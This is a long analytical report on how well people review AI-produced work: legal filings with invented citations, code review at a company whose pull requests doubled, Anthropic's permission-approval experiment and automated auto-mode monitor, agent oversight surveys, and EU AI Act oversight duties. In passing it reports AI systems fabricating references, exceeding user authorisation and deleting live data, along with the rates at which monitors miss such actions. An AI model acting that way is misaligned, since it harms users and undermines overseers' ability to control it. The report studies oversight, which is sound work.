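Anyone at the firm with access to a legal database could have done the same. Checking whether a case exists takes a few minutes and no knowledge of bankruptcy law, so one junior lawyer could check 40 citations in an afternoon. The rush of an emergency motion may partly explain why nobody at the firm caught the false ones, and attention tends to fade over a long list. The firm's lawyers also had less reason to suspect their own side's document than the opposing lawyers, who could use every false citation against the motion. The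 client, who paid for the motion, would probably have seen only a professional-looking document from a famous firm.

Some tests of AI legal work now treat invented citations as disqualifying. IBTimes UK describes one that gives any submission containing them a zero on the main measure. But an invented case is the easiest legal error to find. A real case that doesn't support the argument is harder to catch, because someone has to read it and understand the point of law. The errors that reach the news are therefore likely to be the ones that are easy to detect, and we can infer little from them about how common the others are.

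Deloitte's Australian firm had a similar failure in 2025. The Associated Press reported in October that the firm would refund part of the 440,000 Australian dollars the government had paid for a report on a computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients. The report cited academic papers that didn't exist and included a made-up quote from a federal judge. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a generative AI model.

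Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors after the government published the report. One reference credited a colleague of his with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He knew her work well enough to be suspicious without searching for the book. Officials at the department could have looked it up in a library catalogue, but non-specialists have no reason to doubt a title that sounds right. They had also paid for an outside review, and Deloitte's name probably reassured them much as good formatting reassures other readers. Deloitte could and should have checked the references, which would have cost less than the refund.

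The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations hadn't changed. If so, the false references weren't supporting the recommendations, and checking every footnote would have done little to help officials decide whether to follow the advice.

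## Reviewing code written by AI

Software teams are usually better placed to check AI work than those officials, because a colleague who knows the program reviews a change before it takes effect. The services that store their code also record who reviewed it, what they wrote and what happened next. Software therefore offers the most evidence on what people do when AI produces work faster than they can check it.

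### From writing to release

A developer or an agent writes a change on a separate copy of the code. A server runs the project's tests on it, a practice called continuous integration, and the author opens a pull request that describes what the change does. One or more colleagues read the change, ask for corrections, and approve or reject it. Someone then merges it into the shared code, and a later release delivers it to users. If it causes trouble, the team can revert it by merging another change that undoes it.

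Suppose an agent speeds up a company's internal website by storing each employee's access rights for a day instead of looking them up for every page. The tests pass because they check that people with access can open the right pages, and nobody thought to test what happens when someone loses access. A reviewer who knows the company may notice that somebody dismissed in the morning could keep reading customer files until the next day. The programs that score METR's tasks miss faults in much the same way as these tests.

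Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) point out in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that review, besides finding faults, spreads knowledge of the code, trains newer staff and keeps a team aware of what its members are changing. In the example, the author learns a rule about dismissed staff, and the reviewer learns where the website now keeps access rights, so two people can help when something goes wrong.

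Agarwal and colleagues used language models to sort 3,100 web articles and Reddit threads about code review, then built a theory from them largely by hand. Many practitioners in these sources worry about comprehension debt, which builds up when a team merges code that none of its members understands. In the theory, shallow review adds to this debt, which makes the next review harder because reviewers need to know the existing code to judge a change. These links are hypotheses drawn from what practitioners argue online.

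### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of an unnamed mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company set no limit on what developers could spend on AI tools, so He and colleagues suggest reading their results as an upper bound for the industry.

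The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of the company's pull requests were labeled as written by AI.

AI may not account for the whole rise. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase at April's level of use. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted AI, give an average effect of 14% to 18% over the months since adoption, and neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

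Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, although Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor example suggests they would. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. But none of these checks measures what the extra code accomplished.

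The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Lines of code per reviewer grew even more.

The next table starts from 100 pull requests before the surge and applies He and colleagues' percentages to the growth in volume, so the counts are approximate.

| What people did | Share before | Share in April 2026 | Count before | Count in April 2026 |
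|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| Nothing on record | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100 | 310 |

The number of pull requests that people commented on grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers. Nearly all the remaining growth was in pull requests that people approved without comment or that no person reviewed. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment about doubled. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

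Reviewers may approve code without comment after reading it carefully, and the comments they do leave may be trivial, so the records can't show how much of this review would have caught a serious error.

After adjusting for size, AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. They also drew about 9% more human comments. Among changes that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from first commit (the author's first saved version) to merging before the surge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. But the company's overall delays shrank again, mainly because fewer changes waited for a human comment.

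The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April figure works out to about $19 per pull request, or less than 12 minutes of an engineer's time at the $100 an hour used in the earlier examples. A careful review can cost more than that, so cheaper code generation would do little to lower the total cost of a pull request.

### Why steady revert rates don't settle quality

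He and colleagues call the merge rate "essentially flat", although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%, and because volume also grew, their number rose about fivefold. Some may still have been open when the data ended. A high merge rate is also weaker evidence of quality when fewer people check what gets merged.

Reverts are better evidence because they come after merging. If thinner review had let through many more faults, reverts should have made up a larger share of pull requests, but their share fell slightly. For further evidence, He and colleagues checked how often authors had to repair their own work. In the week after merging an AI-labelled change, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than in the week after merging another change. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open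 a new feature, so they were probably busier. The researchers take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out slower damage.

A team can revert a fault only if somebody notices it. For example, a change that makes a website store access rights for a day would speed it up without making it crash, so nobody would have a reason to undo the change until a dismissed employee misused their old access. Liu and colleagues traced 464,900 faults in AI-written code in public projects and found that about 23% were still in the latest version. Most of those only made the code hard to maintain, and people seldom revert code for that reason.

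Teams also often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. At the company He and colleagues studied, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times and new features 2.1 times. The researchers didn't have access to the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or with faults in new AI-written code.

Comparing AI-labelled pull requests with others doesn't resolve this. A smaller share of the AI-labelled ones are reverts, but that measures how often they undo earlier changes, not how often they are later undone. The label may also go mostly to safer changes.

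The published figures fit three possible explanations for the steady revert rate. Human review may never have caught many of the faults that lead to reverts. Half of the pull requests were already approved without comment before the surge. The company may also have kept people reviewing its riskiest changes, or its AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch.

### Who reviews agents' work on GitHub

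Open-source projects, which anyone can read and propose changes to, leave similar records in public. Many researchers use AIDev, a collection of over 932,000 pull requests from GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, that identifies those written by coding agents. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests from its more popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review. Of the rest, 59% had only AI reviewers, 10% only human reviewers and 31% both. A person commented on about 16% of all 33,596.

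That figure probably understates human review, because Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed. A maintainer (someone who looks after the project) may have read the code and merged it without commenting. By the same rule, about half of the pull requests at the company with the doubling target would have counted as unreviewed by humans, although a person had approved them.

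AI authorship also doesn't seem to keep people from reviewing code. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of those written by agents and 30.8% of those written by people. But about a quarter of their comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% of their comments on people's pull requests. Duma and colleagues didn't control for the size or difficulty of the changes.

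Reviews of AI-written code may take more effort when they happen. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. (This is not the Rahman whose team measured how long AI-written code lasts.) Some of the extra rounds may come from instructions to agents, since each instruction produces a new version to review. But a study by He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds.

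Rounds per review can rise even as the average pull request gets less review, because rounds are counted only on pull requests that somebody reviewed. If human review falls from 89% of pull requests to 68%, as it did at the company with the doubling target, and each review takes 11.8% more rounds, human review rounds per pull request fall by about 15%.

### Opposite results from the same data

Studies that use AIDev disagree on whether agents' pull requests are larger or smaller than people's, and on whether projects accept them more or less often. Agarwal and colleagues cite the same study for both claims about size. The disagreements come partly from what each team chose to include.

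The choice of agents has a large effect on acceptance. The table uses counts from *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026), which covers AIDev's Python projects with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). The paper's caption garbles the column of merged pull requests, but the column names make it fairly clear which column is which.

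| Agent | Pull requests | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6,057 | 90% |
| Claude Code | 219 | 76% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,259 | 69% |
| Cursor | 541 | 54% |
| Devin | 1,355 | 38% |

Overall, about 77% of these pull requests were merged. Leaving out Codex, which wrote nearly two-thirds of them, lowers the rate to 55%. If 65% of people's pull requests in the same projects were merged, agents would have a higher merge rate than people only when Codex was included.

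The gap in merge rates between Codex and Devin may reflect when pull requests are opened rather than the quality of the code. If developers inspect one agent's work privately and open a pull request only when they like it, that agent's merge rate will be high, while an agent that opens a pull request as soon as it starts will have its failures counted too.

The choice of projects affects review rates in the same way. Duma and colleagues found that 39% of agents' pull requests received some review across all the popular projects, compared with 71% in the projects that also had human-written pull requests in the sample.

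Measured rates of independent review also depend on who counts as a reviewer. In a different dataset, Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who launched the agent, while 21.5% of human-written ones had no independent reviewer. Agents' work gets independent review more often than people's work if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less often if the developer counts as the author. Both choices are reasonable, because the developer didn't write the code but did ask for it and may want it merged.

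Review practices are also changing quickly. In the same dataset, over half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. At the company with the doubling target, human review became less common over a similar period. Yu and colleagues found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Part of the difference might be that an open-source project can slow down or turn contributions away when reviewers are overloaded, while a company with a deadline has more reason to let changes through.

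Results on speed also conflict, for a similar reason. In public projects, agents' pull requests merge several times faster than people's, perhaps because many come from developers who can approve their own agent's work. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author, in the same month and of similar size, the AI-labelled ones took about 22% longer overall.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number of merged human ones and found that agents' changes were about as likely or less likely to introduce bugs. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. The study covered only merged work, so reviewers had already rejected the changes they judged worst, and the result can't show how good agents' code would be without review.

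### What reviewers want to see

Reviewers say they need stronger evidence for AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the risky behaviour are usually enough to approve | 41.0% | 23.8% |
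| Reasoning through all the critical cases is usually enough | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block approval while part of the change is uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would approve and record the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Rewrites some of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

Their doubts about tests make sense when the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests. For example, an agent that never considered dismissed employees will leave them out of both the code and the tests. Some respondents described AI-written tests that look thorough but repeat the code's assumptions.

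The survey also found that reviewers want a person who can answer for the change. When first deciding how much to trust AI-written code, 57.5% considered the expertise of the person who prompted the AI, while 32.3% considered the reputation of the tool. Reviewers often work out the reason for a human-written change by asking its author, but the person who submitted an agent's code may not know the reason.

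These demands make checking slow. A reviewer can finish quickly by accepting passing tests, but working through every critical case repeats much of the thinking that the agent was supposed to save.

People may not review code the way they say they do in a survey. The company's records show silent approvals growing, while the survey's respondents describe stricter review. The survey recruited partly among people who had commented on pull requests, so it may have missed those who approve without commenting. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed code revisions. Labelling a revision as AI-written had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Respondents may intend to be stricter with AI-written code and still miss faults in a long, complicated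 change.

### Who pays for the review

AI saves time for the developer who writes a change, but a different person usually has to check it. Suppose a change used to take three hours to write and half an hour to review. With AI, writing it takes one hour, and reviewing it takes 45 minutes because the reviewer has to work out its purpose. The total falls from 3.5 hours to 1.75. But if the developer then submits twice as many changes, review time rises from half an hour to an hour and a half, while the developer works one hour less than before.

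When an author doesn't explain, test or take responsibility for code, Rahman and colleagues call the work left to reviewers "reviewability debt". In their survey, 77.8% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 57.7% said the increase was moderate or significant. These figures reflect respondents' impressions, and people who felt overloaded may have been more likely to answer.

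Reviewers have responded by shifting some of the work back to contributors. Of 200 respondents who described changes in their practice, 62.5% said they now check code more actively, for example by running it. Nearly 60% ask for a reason, a disclosure of AI use or a person who will take responsibility for the change, and 45% ask for smaller changes or limit what they will review. Hora and Robbes, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects they examined. About three-quarters of those policies permit AI help, and a similar share require human involvement.

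Some of the burden falls on newcomers. According to the same paper, Afroz and colleagues studied 294 projects and estimated that the merge rate of one-time contributors was about 18% lower than it would have been without AI-generated contributions. More than a quarter of the substantive answers on communication described reviews of AI-written code as more direct or less like teaching. If reviewers stop explaining because they assume a machine wrote the code, a beginner who wrote it with some AI help learns less, and projects later have fewer people who can review code.

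### Separating missing review from AI authorship

When unreviewed AI-written code causes a failure, the fault may lie with the author, the missing review, or neither. Suppose AI and human code are equally good. One in 1,000 reviewed changes causes a serious failure, as do three in 1,000 unreviewed changes. A company that makes 1,000 changes and reviews 89% of them would have about 1.2 failures. If it made 3.1 times as many changes and reviewed 68% of them, it would have about 5.1. Growth in volume alone would raise the number to 3.8, and the drop in review would add the other 1.3, so none of the increase would come from AI authorship.

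If AI wrote 90% of the changes and its code failed as often as human code, it would also have written about 90% of the changes that failed. An investigator could easily blame AI-written code for an increase in failures that came from missing review and a larger number of changes. To learn whether AI code fails more often, the investigator would have to compare failure rates for AI-written and human-written changes of similar difficulty that had the same kind of review.

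The company's records can't provide that comparison, because AI use and automated review grew together and the company decided which changes people would review. A firm could get better evidence by taking a random sample of the changes that would otherwise skip human review and giving each one to a reviewer with enough time and knowledge to find serious faults. Counting the faults separately for AI-written and human-written changes would show how many get through without human review and whether AI-written code needs more of it. The human-written group is already small, at about one change in ten, and may consist mostly of jobs that developers didn't trust to AI.

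## How much human review companies apply

The records of the company that doubled its pull requests can't show how many of the approvals without comments followed a careful reading. The same gap exists wherever people check AI work. For example, a bank's policy may say that a loan officer confirms every credit decision an AI system proposes, and its database may record her click for each one. The bank still may not know whether she would notice a wrongly refused loan.

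Her bank has a stated policy (the review a company or a law calls for) and a recorded approval. Review is effective if it would have caught a serious error had there been one. Surveys of managers provide evidence about policy, and sometimes only about intentions, while software logs provide evidence about approvals. Effective review is harder to measure because somebody has to know where the errors are, either by planting them or by waiting until they do damage.

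### Clicking "approve"

Claude Code normally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 7, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks.

Anthropic thinks the 97% suggests that many users click without reading, but the figure alone doesn't prove it. Most requests are probably for harmless commands, as Anthropic acknowledges. A user who read every request and refused only the 3% that deserved it would have the same approval rate as one who refused 3% at random. The comparison with plans doesn't prove it either. A plan contains more to disagree with, and a user may reject a sensible one because she prefers another approach.

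To find out whether people would stop a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran, even if the tester approved it.

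The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time. They stopped about 17% of those that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which an AI model reviews risky actions in place of the user. It stopped 89%, and its rate didn't fall in longer sessions. The published counts imply this breakdown:

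| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding human review to the automated check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. People stopped 5% of the commands the check missed, compared with 15% of those it caught.

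Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results to justify a new default setting. The testers also had little at stake, because they were working in a test environment and would not have to explain a deleted database to colleagues. But they may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. The 13.6% is therefore a rough guide to what developers do on their own code, and it could be too high or too low.

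The 89% should be read alongside the share of harmless actions the check blocks, because a check that refused everything would score 100%. In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported testing the check on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, where it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and in August it still advised people to review such changes themselves. The experiment suggests that people seldom review carefully when asked for permission.

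The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make them safe. He points out that the automated check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, the remedy Holmstrom and Milgrom suggested for work that is hard to measure.

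Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task, and flagged sessions aren't typical.

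Developers can reasonably approve requests without reading them, given how long reading takes. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a careful reading takes 15 seconds. A developer then spends over four hours reading for each dangerous request, which costs $417 at the $100 an hour used earlier. That is cheap for protecting a company's customer database but expensive for protecting a folder of drafts, and she can't tell which is at risk until she has read the request.

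Many users have turned off some or all of the permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve some commands in advance, and some of these rules allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the requests that still reached a person.

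Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on August 14. In October, Anthropic announced that it would also make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps. Users with this default no longer approve most actions one by one, so most human checking happens on the finished work. Teams at Adobe and Nuro already run Claude Code this way, and their engineers review the pull requests it produces. If the final review is thin, like many of those in the previous section, the work would get little human checking.

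### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users give up step-by-step approval as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work before Claude stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

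Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise Claude. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. The August experiment gives this interpretation some support. If people stop only about one dangerous command in seven, they lose little protection by giving up approval requests.

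Many interruptions, however, are not for catching errors. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user already had enough help to continue alone. If only the first group counts as correcting the work, checking rose much less than the increase in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns suggests.

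Like Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation, interrupting works only if the user can stop the harm in time or undo it afterwards. On Anthropic's public API, the service other companies use to build Claude into their own products, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. But longer tasks are more likely to include one. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one.

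Review also depends on the user watching. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, although the median stayed around 45 seconds. On the API, a person was involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on the most complex, so people were least involved in the tasks that are hardest to check afterwards. Anthropic calls these figures upper bounds because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who delegate more.

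On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. These questions can direct a user's attention to the difficult points, but they also mean that the agent chooses some of the times when a person checks its work. Anthropic notes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments. Claude also won't ask about a mistake it doesn't recognise.

Experienced users may also have been more willing to delegate from the start, which would explain part of the trend. Anthropic counted only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was a keen user, averaging about five sessions a day.

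Experienced users seem to have adopted a different, and possibly better, way of steering the work, but it provides less protection against a single damaging action than a careful approver would. Anthropic didn't measure how many serious errors went uninterrupted, so its figures can't show how effective either method is. The figures are also of limited use for judging oversight in other fields, because software is unusually easy to test and undo.

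### What companies say they do

Evidence on other kinds of work comes mostly from interviews and surveys. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of people who build agents, both conducted between April and November 2025. Its analysis covers 86 systems in regular use or in a pilot. Of the 60 systems with an answer about how many steps they took before a person intervened, 68% took at most ten. Of the 31 with an answer about evaluation, 74% relied on people to judge whether the output was correct.

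These samples are small. Sampling error alone means the true figure behind the 74% could be between about 57% and 86%. Many respondents also came from the researchers' own networks and events. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. An "intervention" may also be just a user typing the next request.

The interviews are more useful, because they show why companies restrict their agents. Teams that build coding agents can compile the code and run tests, but most others can't quickly tell whether the work is right. One team's agent helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment, and the team learns of mistakes only when money is lost or a patient's approval comes late. Sixteen of the 20 teams had their agents follow steps that people set in advance. One agent that diagnoses faults in live systems isn't allowed to change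 anything, so an engineer has to act on its report.

Some teams save expert time by having a second model score its confidence in each answer. Experts receive the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the rest. Only the random sample can reveal mistakes in answers the second model scored with high confidence. It resembles Townsend's random audits, but is meant to detect errors rather than deter them.

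By the summer of 2026, some companies no longer required human approval for some changes made by AI agents. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August survey by the technology news site VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents, 32% said they already let agents make certain low-risk changes to live systems based on automated tests, with no human review. Another 24% were building towards this within a year. The two groups together made up 56%, compared with 75% in July. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% in July to 42% in August.

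A change that large in one month may partly reflect who answered the survey. VentureBeat surveyed a different self-selected group of readers and panel members each time, and the August group had only 140 people, including some whose organisations don't use agents. More of them had the final say on buying AI than in July, but that doesn't explain the fall, because the share also dropped from 88% to 61% among those final decision-makers. The two groups probably differed in other ways, since the share of respondents using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, and companies seldom adopt anything that fast. The August figures are better evidence of these companies' position that month than of a change since July.

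Respondents' budgets also didn't match their stated caution. When asked which reliability expense would grow most over the next year, 30% named human review, about the same as the 31% in July. If a company keeps human approval while its agents produce more work, but doesn't pay for more reviewers, each reviewer will have to check the work less closely.

In the same survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI systems before release said that a system had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year. Machine Learning Times' *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) puts the figure at one half, citing VentureBeat's June survey of 157 companies. Both figures measure the share of respondents reporting at least one such failure, not the share of systems that failed. If every company released 20 tested systems a year, a 4.6% chance of failure for each would produce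 the 61%. With three releases a year, the chance would have to be about 27%. A person may also have approved some of the failed systems, so the 61% doesn't show that human review would have prevented the failures.

Other surveys mainly record attitudes and plans:

| Survey | Respondents | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, July 2025 | 603 business and technology leaders worldwide | 6% of companies fully trust agents to run core processes on their own |
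| Deloitte, August to September 2025 | 3,235 leaders in 24 countries | 74% plan to use agents within two years, and 21% have a mature model for governing autonomous agents |
| Deloitte, April to June 2026 | 501 US leaders whose organisations at least pilot agents | 61% expect most agents to be generally autonomous within four years, and 70% don't feel they can trust and govern them |
| McKinsey, May to June 2026 | 1,719 participants | 40% of those at companies with over $1 billion in revenue say that they are scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier |

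The figures come, in order, from Lichtenberg (2025) in Fortune, Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), and *The state of AI in 2026* by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026). Workato and Amazon Web Services, which sell automation and cloud services, sponsored the Harvard survey. Deloitte and McKinsey sell advice on adopting AI. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as "mature" or "trust".

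The surveys suggest that companies' use of agents is growing faster than their confidence in controlling them. The surveys contain little on how much time reviewers spend and nothing on what reviewers catch. According to ICTbusiness' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns*, the companies that earn most from AI in McKinsey's survey are more likely than others to build human validation into their processes. But these companies make up only about 6% of respondents and are also about three times as likely to have redesigned their workflows, so human validation may not explain their higher earnings from AI.

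### The duty of oversight in EU law

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include some of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and public administration. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the requirement as amended in July 2026, says providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, with safeguards that match each system's risks, autonomy and setting.

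The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt from this two-person check where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

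Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, companies and authorities that use the systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the systems and keep their logs for at least six months.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law postponed them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amending law took effect on July 27. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists and August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate. Most coding work will fall outside both groups.

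The Act requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively, but it sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. A bank could train its loan officer, warn her about automation bias, give her full authority to overrule the system and keep every log, and she might still approve most of its mistakes. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty to make overseers aware of the bias will be hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Anthropic's testers illustrate the second point. They caught fewer dangerous commands the more requests they had already answered, and a warning about automation bias wouldn't have reduced the number of requests.

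In a February report, Anthropic advised lawmakers against requiring people to approve every action, arguing that this adds friction without necessarily adding safety. The company benefits from lighter rules, but its August results are consistent with the advice. Article 14 doesn't require step-by-step approval, so a company could comply by having people monitor the system and intervene.

Regulators could still ask whether the monitoring works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses empirical tests of whether oversight is effective, among other ways of checking compliance. A bank could run such a test by slipping wrong decisions into its loan officer's normal queue. If she caught all 30 planted errors, the bank could be about 95% confident that she catches more than 90% of errors like them. If she caught 25, her true rate could be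 anywhere from about 66% to 93%. At half an hour per case, the test would take her 15 hours. Inventing realistic errors would probably take more work, and if they were easier to spot than the system's real ones, the test would overstate how many of those she catches.

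## When a weak checker can verify a stronger worker

Planting errors shows how many faults a reviewer catches, but it doesn't speed up her review. Computer scientists have studied whether a checker with little time or ability can reliably check a worker who has far more of both. They have found several ways to do it, each of which works only under certain conditions.

### Proofs that a small program can check

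A proof assistant is software in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. Lean, one that many mathematicians use, passes every proof to its kernel, a small program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so someone who trusts the kernel can accept a proof from an unreliable or even hostile author without reading it.

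But the theorem may mean less than it seems to, depending on its definitions. Suppose a bank wants proof that its software never lets an account go below zero, and the formal statement records balances as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers gives 0. The theorem is then true of any software, and the kernel will accept a one-line proof of it. A theorem with contradictory assumptions is just as worthless, because anything follows from them.

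Formal proof used to take too much work for most purposes. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. The project took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into the proof. The specification ran to about 4,900 lines, so anyone who wanted to know what the team had proved had to read a document more than half as long as the code. This is close to Wentworth's complaint that writing a specification takes as much work as writing the program. The proof also assumed that the hardware and the compiler worked correctly.

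AI is reducing the work of writing formal proofs more than the work of reading their specifications. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

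### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced largely by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it claims full or partial success on roughly 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. At $100 an hour, $1,000 pays for only ten hours of a specialist's time, and many of the manuscripts are over 100 pages long.

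Only some of the results came with Lean proofs. Leech and colleagues give the share as 42%, while Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives 127 of the 372 problems, or 34%. The figures may differ because the sources define a complete formalisation differently.

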